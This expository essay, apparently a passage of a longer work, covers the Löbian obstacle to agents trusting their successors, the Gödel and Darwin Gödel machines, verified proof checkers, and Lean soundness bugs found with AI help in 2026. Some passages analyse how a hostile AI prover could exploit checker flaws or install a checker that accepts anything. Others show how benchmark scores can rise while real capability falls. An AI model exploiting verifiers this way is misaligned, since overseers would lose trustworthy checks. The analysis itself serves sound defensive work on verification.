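A commenter on the online post *reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox* objects that the chain of reasoning has no base case. If time is finite, or if the first agent builds in an order that cannot descend forever, some agent will eventually press the button. For example, a deadline at step 100 would make agent 100 press it. This is a good practical remedy for tasks that can have a deadline, but the agents' reasoning would still be faulty because it would approve endless delay whenever no deadline was set.

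### A number the theory cannot determine

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff also proposed a parametric approach, which lets every generation use the same theory. It adds to T a symbol κ for a whole number whose value the axioms leave open. The extended theory, Tκ, has this axiom for every formula φ:

if κ > 0 and Tκ proves φ(κ), then φ(κ − 1).

Let φ(κ) be "no tank bursts in the next κ steps", and suppose the successor acts only when it proves this about its action. If κ is positive, the parent can then conclude that no tank bursts in the κ − 1 steps after the handover. The handover takes one step, so if that step is safe, the parent has proved that no tank bursts in the κ steps after its own decision. If κ is 0, the claim is trivially true. The parent's decision therefore passes the same test as the successor's, and each generation can approve the next without a countdown.

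If T is sound, we can show by induction on κ that Tκ is consistent. When κ is 0, the new axiom is trivially true. If all the axioms are true when κ is n, then everything Tκ proves is also true when κ is n, which is what the new axiom requires when κ is n + 1. The axioms are therefore true for every value of κ, so we can conclude from outside the theory that the plant is safe for any number of steps.

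Löb's theorem causes no contradiction here because Tκ proves only "if κ is positive, then Tκ is consistent", and it cannot prove that κ is positive. This also limits what the parent agent can conclude from its successor's proofs. If the successor proves that a program never outputs 7, a claim that does not mention κ, the parent can conclude only that if κ is positive, the program never outputs 7. The approach works best for goals that can be stated as "nothing bad happens in the next κ steps", but κ does not correspond to anything in the agent's surroundings.

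### Sound chains for safety properties

Fallenstein's note replaces the unsound chain with an infinite series of sound theories. The theorem behind the procrastination paradox does not apply to this series, because each theory proves only that the next one is consistent.

Consistency is enough for many safety claims. Suppose the plant's world model is a computation, and Tₙ₊₁ proves that no tank ever bursts. If this were false, a tank would burst at some step, and Tₙ₊₁ could also prove that it bursts by computing the model up to that step, which would make Tₙ₊₁ inconsistent. Since Tₙ proves that Tₙ₊₁ is consistent, Tₙ can conclude that no tank ever bursts. An agent that reasons in Tₙ can therefore approve a successor that reasons in Tₙ₊₁, and each successor can approve the next in the same way, without end.

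The argument works when a finite calculation would reveal any violation, as is true of safety properties in Lamport's sense. "Someone eventually presses the button" is a liveness property. No finite calculation could show that it is false, so the agent cannot use the argument to justify waiting.

Fallenstein and Soares extend the method to agents that maximise total reward, with later rewards counting for less, provided that the rewards are computable. This extension is the most promising of the partial solutions because it covers many of the claims people want to prove about AI systems. It still requires a computable world model, and it does not let an agent accept every mathematical theorem its successor might prove. *Embedded Agency* adds that the results so far cover only limited ways of making decisions, such as accepting any option that is good enough.

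### The Gödel machine

In 2003, Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel machine, the best-known design for a self-improving system of this kind. It can rewrite any part of its own program, including the part that searches for proofs, but only after it proves that the rewrite will increase its expected utility.

Fallenstein and Soares argue that the Gödel machine has two difficulties with self-reference. The first is the Löbian obstacle. A Gödel machine cannot prove the consistency of a new version that checks proofs in the same theory, so it could justify a new proof-checking version only if that version used a weaker theory.

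The second difficulty is that the machine must prove that rewriting itself is better than continuing unchanged. Suppose it considers a rewrite that would double its speed. If its theory T were inconsistent, the unchanged machine could prove anything, so it might by luck approve the best possible policy at the next step. This would be an absurd reason to wait, but T cannot rule out the possibility because it cannot prove its own consistency. The machine therefore cannot prove that the faster version is strictly better than the unchanged one.

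These arguments show that a natural way to justify rewrites fails in a simplified model of the Gödel machine, but not that the machine could never prove any rewrite useful. The model differs from the original design, for instance by treating time as a series of large steps.

Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Improvement Problem*, identify another drawback of requiring proof. They give a program a score of 1 if it outputs 1 on input 0, and 0 otherwise. Replacing program p with program q is an improvement if p scores 0 and q scores 1. A machine can list every improvement that a fixed proof system can prove. No machine can list every true improvement, because that would require identifying all the programs that never output 1 on input 0, including those that run forever. If the proof system missed only finitely many improvements, we could add them to its list by hand to complete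 it, so it must miss infinitely many. If its proofs are sound, the system never accepts a false improvement, so requiring proof limits progress but does not reduce safety.

### Testing each new version

The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Jenny Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2025, replaces the proof with tests. A coding agent rewrites its own program, and the system measures the share of programming benchmark tasks that each new version solves. It keeps an archive of working versions as starting points for further rewrites. Testing does not require the agent to prove that its own theory is sound, so the Löbian obstacle does not arise, but the results are evidence only about the benchmark tasks.

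Moser and colleagues show how repeated testing can mislead even when every measurement is accurate. Suppose a benchmark has six tasks and a time limit. The first version of a system solves all six, but too slowly to score. Each new version solves one more task within the limit and fails one more completely, so the score rises while the number of tasks the system can solve at all falls.

| Version | Solved in time | Solved too slowly | Failed | Test score | Tasks it can solve |
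|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| 1 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The test score rises at every step while the number of tasks the system can solve falls from six to three. No version attempts deception. Moser and colleagues recommend occasionally repeating the evaluation with a longer time limit, which would reveal the loss. It is not yet known how quickly such losses can build up when a system adapts to the testing schedule.

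This example is invented, and a user who needs every answer within the time limit might well prefer the last version. It still shows that scores can rise with every version without the system improving in the way its developers intended.

### Trust held outside the logic

One objection to all this work is that the Löbian obstacle is not a real problem. People rely on mathematical proofs every day without first proving that their logic is sound. The belief that a logic is sound concerns the relation between its symbols and the world, so it has to come from outside the logic. According to this objection, an agent could likewise believe that T is sound and then rely on T-proofs from any source, including a successor.

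The objection holds for proofs that already exist, since an agent can check those and act on them. It also explains why people can build the first agent despite the obstacle, since they can trust T without proving in T that it is sound.

The difficulty returns when the agent decides whether to build the successor. If its belief that T is sound affects that decision, the agent is reasoning in a stronger system, T′, which is T plus the statement that T is sound. In T′ it can approve a successor that relies only on T. But that successor cannot approve a successor of its own in the same way, because it lacks the belief that T is sound. If we give it that belief, it reasons in T′, and the first agent cannot approve it. The agent could instead reason in a system that includes a statement of its own soundness, but by Löb's theorem such a system is inconsistent.

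Defenders of the objection suggest that both agents could hold the extra belief but act only on proofs in T. This works for ordinary actions, such as opening a valve, but building a successor is also an action, and its justification uses the extra belief. If the rule covers every action, the first agent is not allowed to build the successor. If the rule exempts building successors, the agent acts on T′ after all. The objection correctly describes how people use logic, but it does not provide a design for an agent that avoids the problem.

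Other researchers have changed the logic. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent once they allow self-referential sentences, and proposes two replacements that avoid this. To allow self-reference and avoid Löb's theorem, a logic must weaken at least one of the three derivability conditions, so an agent using it loses some ability to reason about its own beliefs.

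*Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) seeks approximate trust in a successor over a limited period instead of exact proof. It argues that self-trust fails because a system lacks an accurate model of how it processes information and makes errors. Such a model could help a system predict which changes will improve it, but it would not remove the Löbian obstacle, because the agent in the chemical plant already has its successor's complete source code and still cannot prove that the successor's proofs will be right.

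## How far a verifier can be trusted by proof

The Löbian obstacle prevents an agent from proving in general that every proof its successor accepts will have a true conclusion. A gatekeeper also relies on a proof checker, but it checks each proof before anyone acts on it, so Löb's theorem does not affect this use. Users still need reasons to trust the checker and the formal system behind it, and proof can supply only some of those reasons.

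### One finished proof and all future proofs

Let φ be "opening this valve is safe", and suppose someone submits a number n as the code of a T-proof of φ. As explained earlier, T proves "if n codes a T-proof of φ, then φ" for each particular n, but generally not the single sentence that covers every n, which is equivalent to □φ → φ. T can also prove that every one of these implications has a T-proof. But to derive the general sentence from this, T would have to infer each implication's truth from its provability, which is itself a form of reflection.

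A checker with a finished certificate needs only one implication, that if this certificate is a valid proof in the theory T that a valve is safe to open, then the valve is safe to open. T can prove this implication, but that proof is weak evidence because it would exist even if T were inconsistent and so proved every valve safe to open. Anyone who acts on a checked proof therefore relies on T being right about valves and on the checker applying T's rules correctly.

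### Small kernels and second opinions

Proof assistants reduce the amount of code that users have to trust. *The Equational Theories Project* (2025), a paper on a large collaboration in algebra, explains how Lean does this. Lean's elaborator translates what people write into a very simple language, and a much smaller program, the kernel, checks the result. If the elaborator or an automated proof search makes a mistake, the kernel should reject the proof. A soundness bug is an error in the kernel that lets someone prove a false statement, and hence a contradiction.

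Lean also runs users' programs while it processes a file, and such a program can add a "theorem" without passing it to the kernel. A tool called lean4checker catches this by sending everything through the kernel again from the beginning. Because it uses the same kernel, it cannot catch errors in the kernel itself. To catch those, users need a kernel written by someone else. A presentation by the Lean project (2026) lists several, written in C++, Rust and Lean, and a public site where anyone can submit another.

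A second kernel takes little compute to run. Carneiro's *Lean4Lean* describes one, written in Lean itself, that checked Lean's main mathematical library in 59 minutes on a laptop processor, compared with 45 minutes for the original kernel.

### Proving a checker correct

A correctness proof for a checker must show that the rules of the logic are sound and that the program follows them. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem limits the first part, since a consistent system strong enough for arithmetic cannot prove that its own rules never lead to a contradiction.

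In 2006, John Harrison verified HOL Light, a proof assistant with a kernel of about 400 lines, as far as he could without having it prove its own consistency, which Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules out. He showed that HOL Light can prove the consistency of its logic minus the axiom that an infinite set exists. He also showed that HOL Light can prove the consistency of its full original logic when given an extra axiom that supplies a larger universe of sets. Harrison verified a detailed model of the kernel, not the code that runs, and the model left out the rules for introducing definitions.

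Candle, which Oskar Abrahamsson and colleagues presented in 2022, closes both gaps. It is a new version of HOL Light, verified down to the machine code. Abrahamsson and colleagues used a different proof assistant, HOL4, to prove that every result Candle outputs is valid in higher-order logic, so users rely on HOL4 instead of Candle's code. Users also have to assume that a large enough universe of sets exists and that the processor behaves as its formal model describes.

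The MetaRocq project did similar work for Coq, a proof assistant now called Rocq. *Coq Coq Correct!* (2020) presents a checker for most of Coq's kernel and proves in Coq that it follows a formal specification of the rules. The proof assumes several properties of those rules, including strong normalisation, which says that every computation in the logic eventually ends. Coq cannot prove this about itself, because its own consistency would follow. Users therefore have to trust the theory instead of the code, which is useful because the theory is stable, while the code has had about one critical bug a year. *Correct and Complete Type Checking and Certified Erasure for Coq, in Coq* (Sozeau, Forster and colleagues, 2024) adds a proof of completeness, so the checker also accepts everything the rules allow. According to Carneiro, the checker cannot yet handle Rocq's standard library, which uses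 features it doesn't support.

Carneiro worked in the opposite order: he wrote a complete checker, then began proving it correct. He has verified its four core functions. One of them tests whether two expressions are equal, and he proved that it returns true only when Lean's rules make them equal. The proof does not yet cover inductive types (such as the whole numbers, which Lean builds up from zero) or the step that adds a new theorem to those already accepted.

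It also relies on conjectures about Lean's rules. One is that an expression never has two different types. Carneiro thought he had proved this in 2019, but later found an error in a lemma. He argues that Lean's soundness is not in doubt, because another proof avoids the conjecture. That proof assumes standard set theory plus the existence of certain very large infinite sets, so it too goes beyond what Lean can prove about itself.

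Even an unfinished verification can find errors. Lean tags each expression with a 20-bit number that records which variables are still open. Carneiro could not prove that the code for this number was correct, because the number can overflow. When it overflowed, the code reported an error but continued with the value 0, which means "no open variables", and the kernel then took shortcuts that are valid only for expressions without open variables. He used a variant of this flaw, with an expression nested about 17 million levels deep, to derive a false equation. Ordinary tests would have been very unlikely to include such an expression.

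### Soundness bugs found in 2026

In the summer of 2026, people using AI systems found several more ways to make Lean accept a false statement. The July flaws appear in the release notes for Lean 4.32.1 (2026) and Lean 4.32.2 (2026), and three of the September flaws appear in the notes for Lean 4.34.0 (2026). Trail of Bits, the security company that published *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), reported the remaining flaw.

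| Published | Flaw | AI system involved | Effect on other checkers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 July | The kernel accepted definitions with undeclared variables | GPT-5.6 Sol | The recommended checking tool was not affected |
| 28 July | The kernel skipped a check on nested inductive types | Not named | The recommended tool was affected; the separate kernel nanoda was not |
| 9 September | A function outside the kernel cut text strings incorrectly | GPT-5.6 | Not reported |
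| 14 September | Stored results made an equality test depend on earlier questions | OpenAI's internal models | nanoda rejected the false proofs |
| 14 September | The kernel answered "no" where it should have rejected the input | OpenAI's internal models | nanoda accepted the false proof; Lean4Lean probably would not |
| 14 September | A 32-bit counter overflowed and corrupted memory | OpenAI's internal models | Only kernels built on Lean's own runtime were affected |

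The 28 July flaw first appeared in a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about whole numbers. skybrian quotes the developers' account in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. Ramana Kumar produced the disproof with AI assistance and published it on 25 July. Three days later Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of a contradiction, and the developers released a fix within an hour of his report.

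A mathematician who checks her own work is unlikely to trigger any of these flaws by accident. According to the September release notes, the three flaws fixed in that release require deliberately constructed input and matter when proofs come from an untrusted source. A gatekeeper is designed to check proofs from such sources.

A second checker also gives less protection against a hostile prover than against honest mistakes. Suppose each of two checkers has a 10% chance of containing an exploitable flaw, independently of the other. An honest mistake gets through only if the same proof happens to trigger both flaws. A hostile prover can write a proof that exploits both, so it succeeds whenever both flaws exist, which has a 1% chance. Kumar demonstrated such a combination with the July bug and an unrelated bug in nanoda that nanoda's developer had just fixed.

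Software around a verified program can also fail. The Lean project reports that a general-purpose AI system rewrote the compression library zlib in Lean and proved that decompressing a compressed file returns the original. *Who Watches the Watchers* (2026) reports two flaws found in tests of lean-zip, a compression program with proofs of this kind. A malicious 156-byte ZIP file made Lean's runtime write past the end of a block of memory, and a flaw in the part that reads archives could make the program fail. The proofs did not rule out these failures because a theorem about files the program has compressed does not cover files an attacker wrote by hand.

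### Towers of theories

If T cannot prove its own consistency, we can add the statement that T is consistent as an axiom. Let T₀ be PA, and let each Tₖ₊₁ be Tₖ plus the axiom "Tₖ is consistent". Alan Turing studied sequences of this kind in 1939. Each step adds theorems. For example, take a program that searches for a PA-proof of 0 = 1 and outputs 7 if it finds one. T₁ proves that this program never outputs 7, but T₀ cannot.

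No theory in the sequence proves its own consistency, and neither does Tω, the theory that combines them all. Tω does prove separately that each Tₖ is consistent. Any proof in Tω uses only finitely many axioms, so it is already a proof in some Tₖ. From outside Tω, we can therefore conclude that it is consistent if every Tₖ is. To prove its own consistency this way, Tω would have to prove "every Tₖ is consistent" as a single sentence, which Gödel's theorem rules out. We can add that sentence as an axiom and continue upwards, but each new theory is still unable to prove its own consistency.

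The higher theories cannot make PA, the lowest one, more credible either. If PA were inconsistent, T₁ would contain PA's contradictions as well as a false axiom, so someone who doubts PA has no reason to believe T₁'s proof that PA is consistent. A soundness proof for a checker is still useful when people trust the axioms but doubt the code.

Turing found that for every true statement that a given search never succeeds, there is a theory one level above Tω that proves it. This does not give us a way to settle Goldbach's conjecture, because the proof depends on how we describe Tω. The description is a program that lists the theories below it. For example, the program could list T₀, T₁, T₂ and so on while testing even numbers, and add the theory one level above the whole sequence to its list if it finds a counterexample to Goldbach.

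If Goldbach's conjecture had a counterexample, Tω would contain the statement of its own consistency and so, by Gödel's theorem, would be inconsistent. The theory one level up has the axiom that Tω is consistent, so it proves that there is no counterexample. But this theory is also inconsistent if the conjecture is false, so we would have to know that the conjecture is true before we could trust the proof.

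In 1962 Solomon Feferman used a stronger axiom at each step: if the theory below proves φ(n) for every number n, then φ(n) is true for every n. He showed that such sequences of theories, continued far enough into the infinite levels, prove every true sentence of arithmetic. The difficulty is again choosing the right description of those levels, because no program can pick out the trustworthy descriptions.

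### Proving consistency one case at a time

Sergei Artemov argues that Gödel's second theorem does not prevent PA from proving its own consistency. Since *The Provability of Consistency* (2019), he has treated "PA is consistent" as an endless series of sentences instead of one general sentence:

"0 does not code a PA-proof of 0 = 1", "1 does not code a PA-proof of 0 = 1", and so on.

*Consistency formula is strictly stronger in PA than PA-consistency* (Artemov, 2025) shows that the general sentence is strictly stronger in PA than the series. PA's failure to prove the general sentence therefore does not show that PA cannot prove the series.

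If PA is consistent, it proves each member of the series by calculation, but that amounts to infinitely many proofs. *Serial Properties, Selector Proofs, and the Provability of Consistency* (2024) asks for one finite object that covers them all. A proof of a series φ(0), φ(1), φ(2) and so on is a pair, which consists of

- a program s that takes a number n and outputs a PA-proof of φ(n)
- a PA-proof that s succeeds for every n.

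A PA-proof of "φ(n) for every n" always gives such a pair, but a pair need not give a PA-proof of the general sentence.

Artemov constructs a pair for the consistency of PA. PA can define truth for arithmetical sentences up to any fixed complexity, though not for all of them at once. Given a PA-proof, his program finds the most complex line and uses the truth definition for that complexity to show that every line is true. Since 0 = 1 is false, it is not one of the lines.

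One objection is that a much simpler pair exists for any theory T that contains enough arithmetic, even an inconsistent one. Here s first tests whether n codes a T-proof of 0 = 1. If it does not, s outputs the calculation that shows this. If it does, s extends that proof to derive "n does not code a T-proof of 0 = 1", since everything follows from a contradiction. T can prove that s always succeeds, so the existence of a pair is no evidence that a theory is consistent. Artemov's construction does not use this trick. It persuades by showing that every line of a proof is true, but someone who doubts PA's axioms has no reason to accept that argument.

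Another objection is that *Serial Properties* relies on PA being consistent to show that a pair gives a proof of each φ(n). If s failed for some n, PA could prove the failure by calculation, which would contradict PA's proof that s never fails. This rules out failure only if PA is consistent, which a sceptic would question.

Both sides accept the theorems and disagree mostly about what the word "consistent" should mean. Artemov's notion fits a checker that handles proofs one at a time. It does not help an agent deciding whether to approve a successor, because the agent needs the general sentence, and proving a series adds no new theorems to PA.

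### Probabilities instead of proofs

A system might be able to trust itself if it gave up certainty. In *Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic* (2013), Paul Christiano and colleagues study a system that assigns a probability P(φ) to every sentence φ, including sentences about P itself. They require that whenever P(φ) lies strictly between two fractions a and b, the system assigns probability 1 to the sentence "P(φ) lies strictly between a and b". The system can therefore determine its own probabilities to within any positive error, but not exactly.

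This small error is enough to avoid the liar paradox. Let λ be a sentence equivalent to P(λ) < 1/2.

- If P(λ) were below 1/2, the system would be certain of this, and therefore certain of λ, so P(λ) would be 1.
- If P(λ) were above 1/2, the system would be certain of that, and therefore certain that λ is false, so P(λ) would be 0.

P(λ) must therefore be exactly 1/2. The system assigns probability 1 to the claim that P(λ) is between 0.499 and 0.501, but it does not settle whether P(λ) is slightly below 1/2. Christiano and colleagues proved that probabilities with the required property can be assigned to all sentences at once. Their proof uses a fixed-point theorem and gives no method for computing the probabilities.

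The system also cannot always use its own probabilities as evidence. If it supposes that P(λ) is below 1/2, it must conclude that λ is certainly true.

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant and colleagues, 2016) gives an algorithm that has a weaker form of self-trust. As Levine explains, a logical inductor sets a price for each sentence every day, as though the sentence were a stock, while a slow process proves more and more theorems. By definition, no trader whose strategy runs in polynomial time can make unlimited profits against a logical inductor with limited risk.

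Self-trust follows from this condition. Suppose that today's price for φ, conditional on next year's price being above 70%, is only 40%. A trader could buy φ on that condition now and sell it next year at a profit. If the inductor repeated such mistakes forever, the trader's profits would be unlimited. The inductor must therefore learn to price φ at about p or more, conditional on its later price exceeding p. The theorem gives partial weight to prices close to p, instead of using a sharp cut-off, to avoid sentences like λ.

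An inductor also assigns high probability to limited claims about the consistency of its formal system T. If T is consistent, the probability the inductor assigns on day n to the claim that T has no proof of a contradiction with at most 10ⁿ symbols approaches 1 as n grows. The same holds for any other computable limit on length. The probability it assigns to the full statement that T is consistent approaches a value strictly between 0 and 1.

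All these results hold only in the long run. They allow bad prices on any finite number of days, and no program can calculate for every sentence how long to wait. If one could, we could wait until the price was within 1/4 of its final value, then answer "yes" if it was above 1/2 and "no" otherwise. This would give "yes" for every provable sentence and "no" for every refutable one. Now take a program D that applies this method to the sentence "D outputs 1", then outputs 0 if the answer is "yes" and 1 if it is "no". D halts, so T can prove what it outputs, and the method's answer is wrong in both cases.

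The known algorithm is also far too slow to use. It gives no useful bound on the error of a decision made today. Its self-trust theorem concerns the later prices of the same inductor, so a redesigned successor would need a separate argument.

### What the users of a gatekeeper accept without proof

In Ammann's plans for ARIA, a database would store only theorems whose proofs had passed a check, so that each would be true "modulo the proof checker and its axioms". The users of a gatekeeper that works this way have to accept several claims that its checker does not prove:

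- The axioms of T are at least consistent. This is enough when a finite calculation would reveal any violation of the property. For other properties, T's relevant theorems must also be true.
- The checker follows T's rules. A soundness proof can support this, but it transfers the trust to whatever checked that proof.
- The compiler, the runtime and the processor execute the checker correctly. Lean now requires a recent version of an arithmetic library because bugs in older versions could lead to false results.
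- The proof contains no hidden assumption. Lean can, for instance, accept the output of compiled code as a step in a proof. Carneiro calls this feature "unsound by design" and left it out of his checker.
- The theorem means what its readers think it means. The kernel does not question definitions, so a mistake in one can make a correct proof worthless.
- The proof is about the system that the operator will run. Ammann points out that people who did not produce a proof need a good reason to believe this.
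- The world model and the specification are adequate.

Users can test, inspect or even prove some of these claims, but each proof needs its own checker, so at some point they have to rely on evidence other than proof.

Suppose an AI system offers a faster checker to replace the old one. Löb's theorem prevents T from proving that everything the new checker accepts is true, because that would require reflection. But the users can ask for a proof in T of a weaker claim, that every sentence the new checker accepts has a T-proof. This claim concerns only what a program does with strings of symbols, so T may well prove it, and the old checker can check the proof. Since the users already trust T, they can infer φ from "T proves φ" themselves.

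Jared Davis built a theorem prover, Milawa, on this principle in 2009. Milawa starts with a very simple proof checker, which it can replace with a more powerful one after proving that the new one accepts only theorems of the original logic. The new checker can then verify another replacement in the same way. T got weaker from one version to the next for some of the self-improving agents, but it does not here, because trust in T still comes from people outside the system.

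This arrangement fails if the first checker has a soundness bug, since a hostile AI could use the bug to install a checker that accepts anything. It also does not cover upgrades that add axioms. An AI system might propose "T is sound" as a new axiom because the axiom makes some proofs much shorter. T cannot justify that change, so people have to decide whether they believe the axiom. If they leave this decision to an AI system that acts only on T-proofs, the Löbian obstacle returns.

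When AI systems write several checkers, users also need to know how independent they are. Two programs by the same model may misunderstand the rules in the same way, just as nanoda shared one of the September flaws with the official kernel. Lean's developers responded to the July bug by promising more testing and more independent checkers. They also advise anyone dealing with malicious proofs to keep both the official kernel and nanoda up to date.
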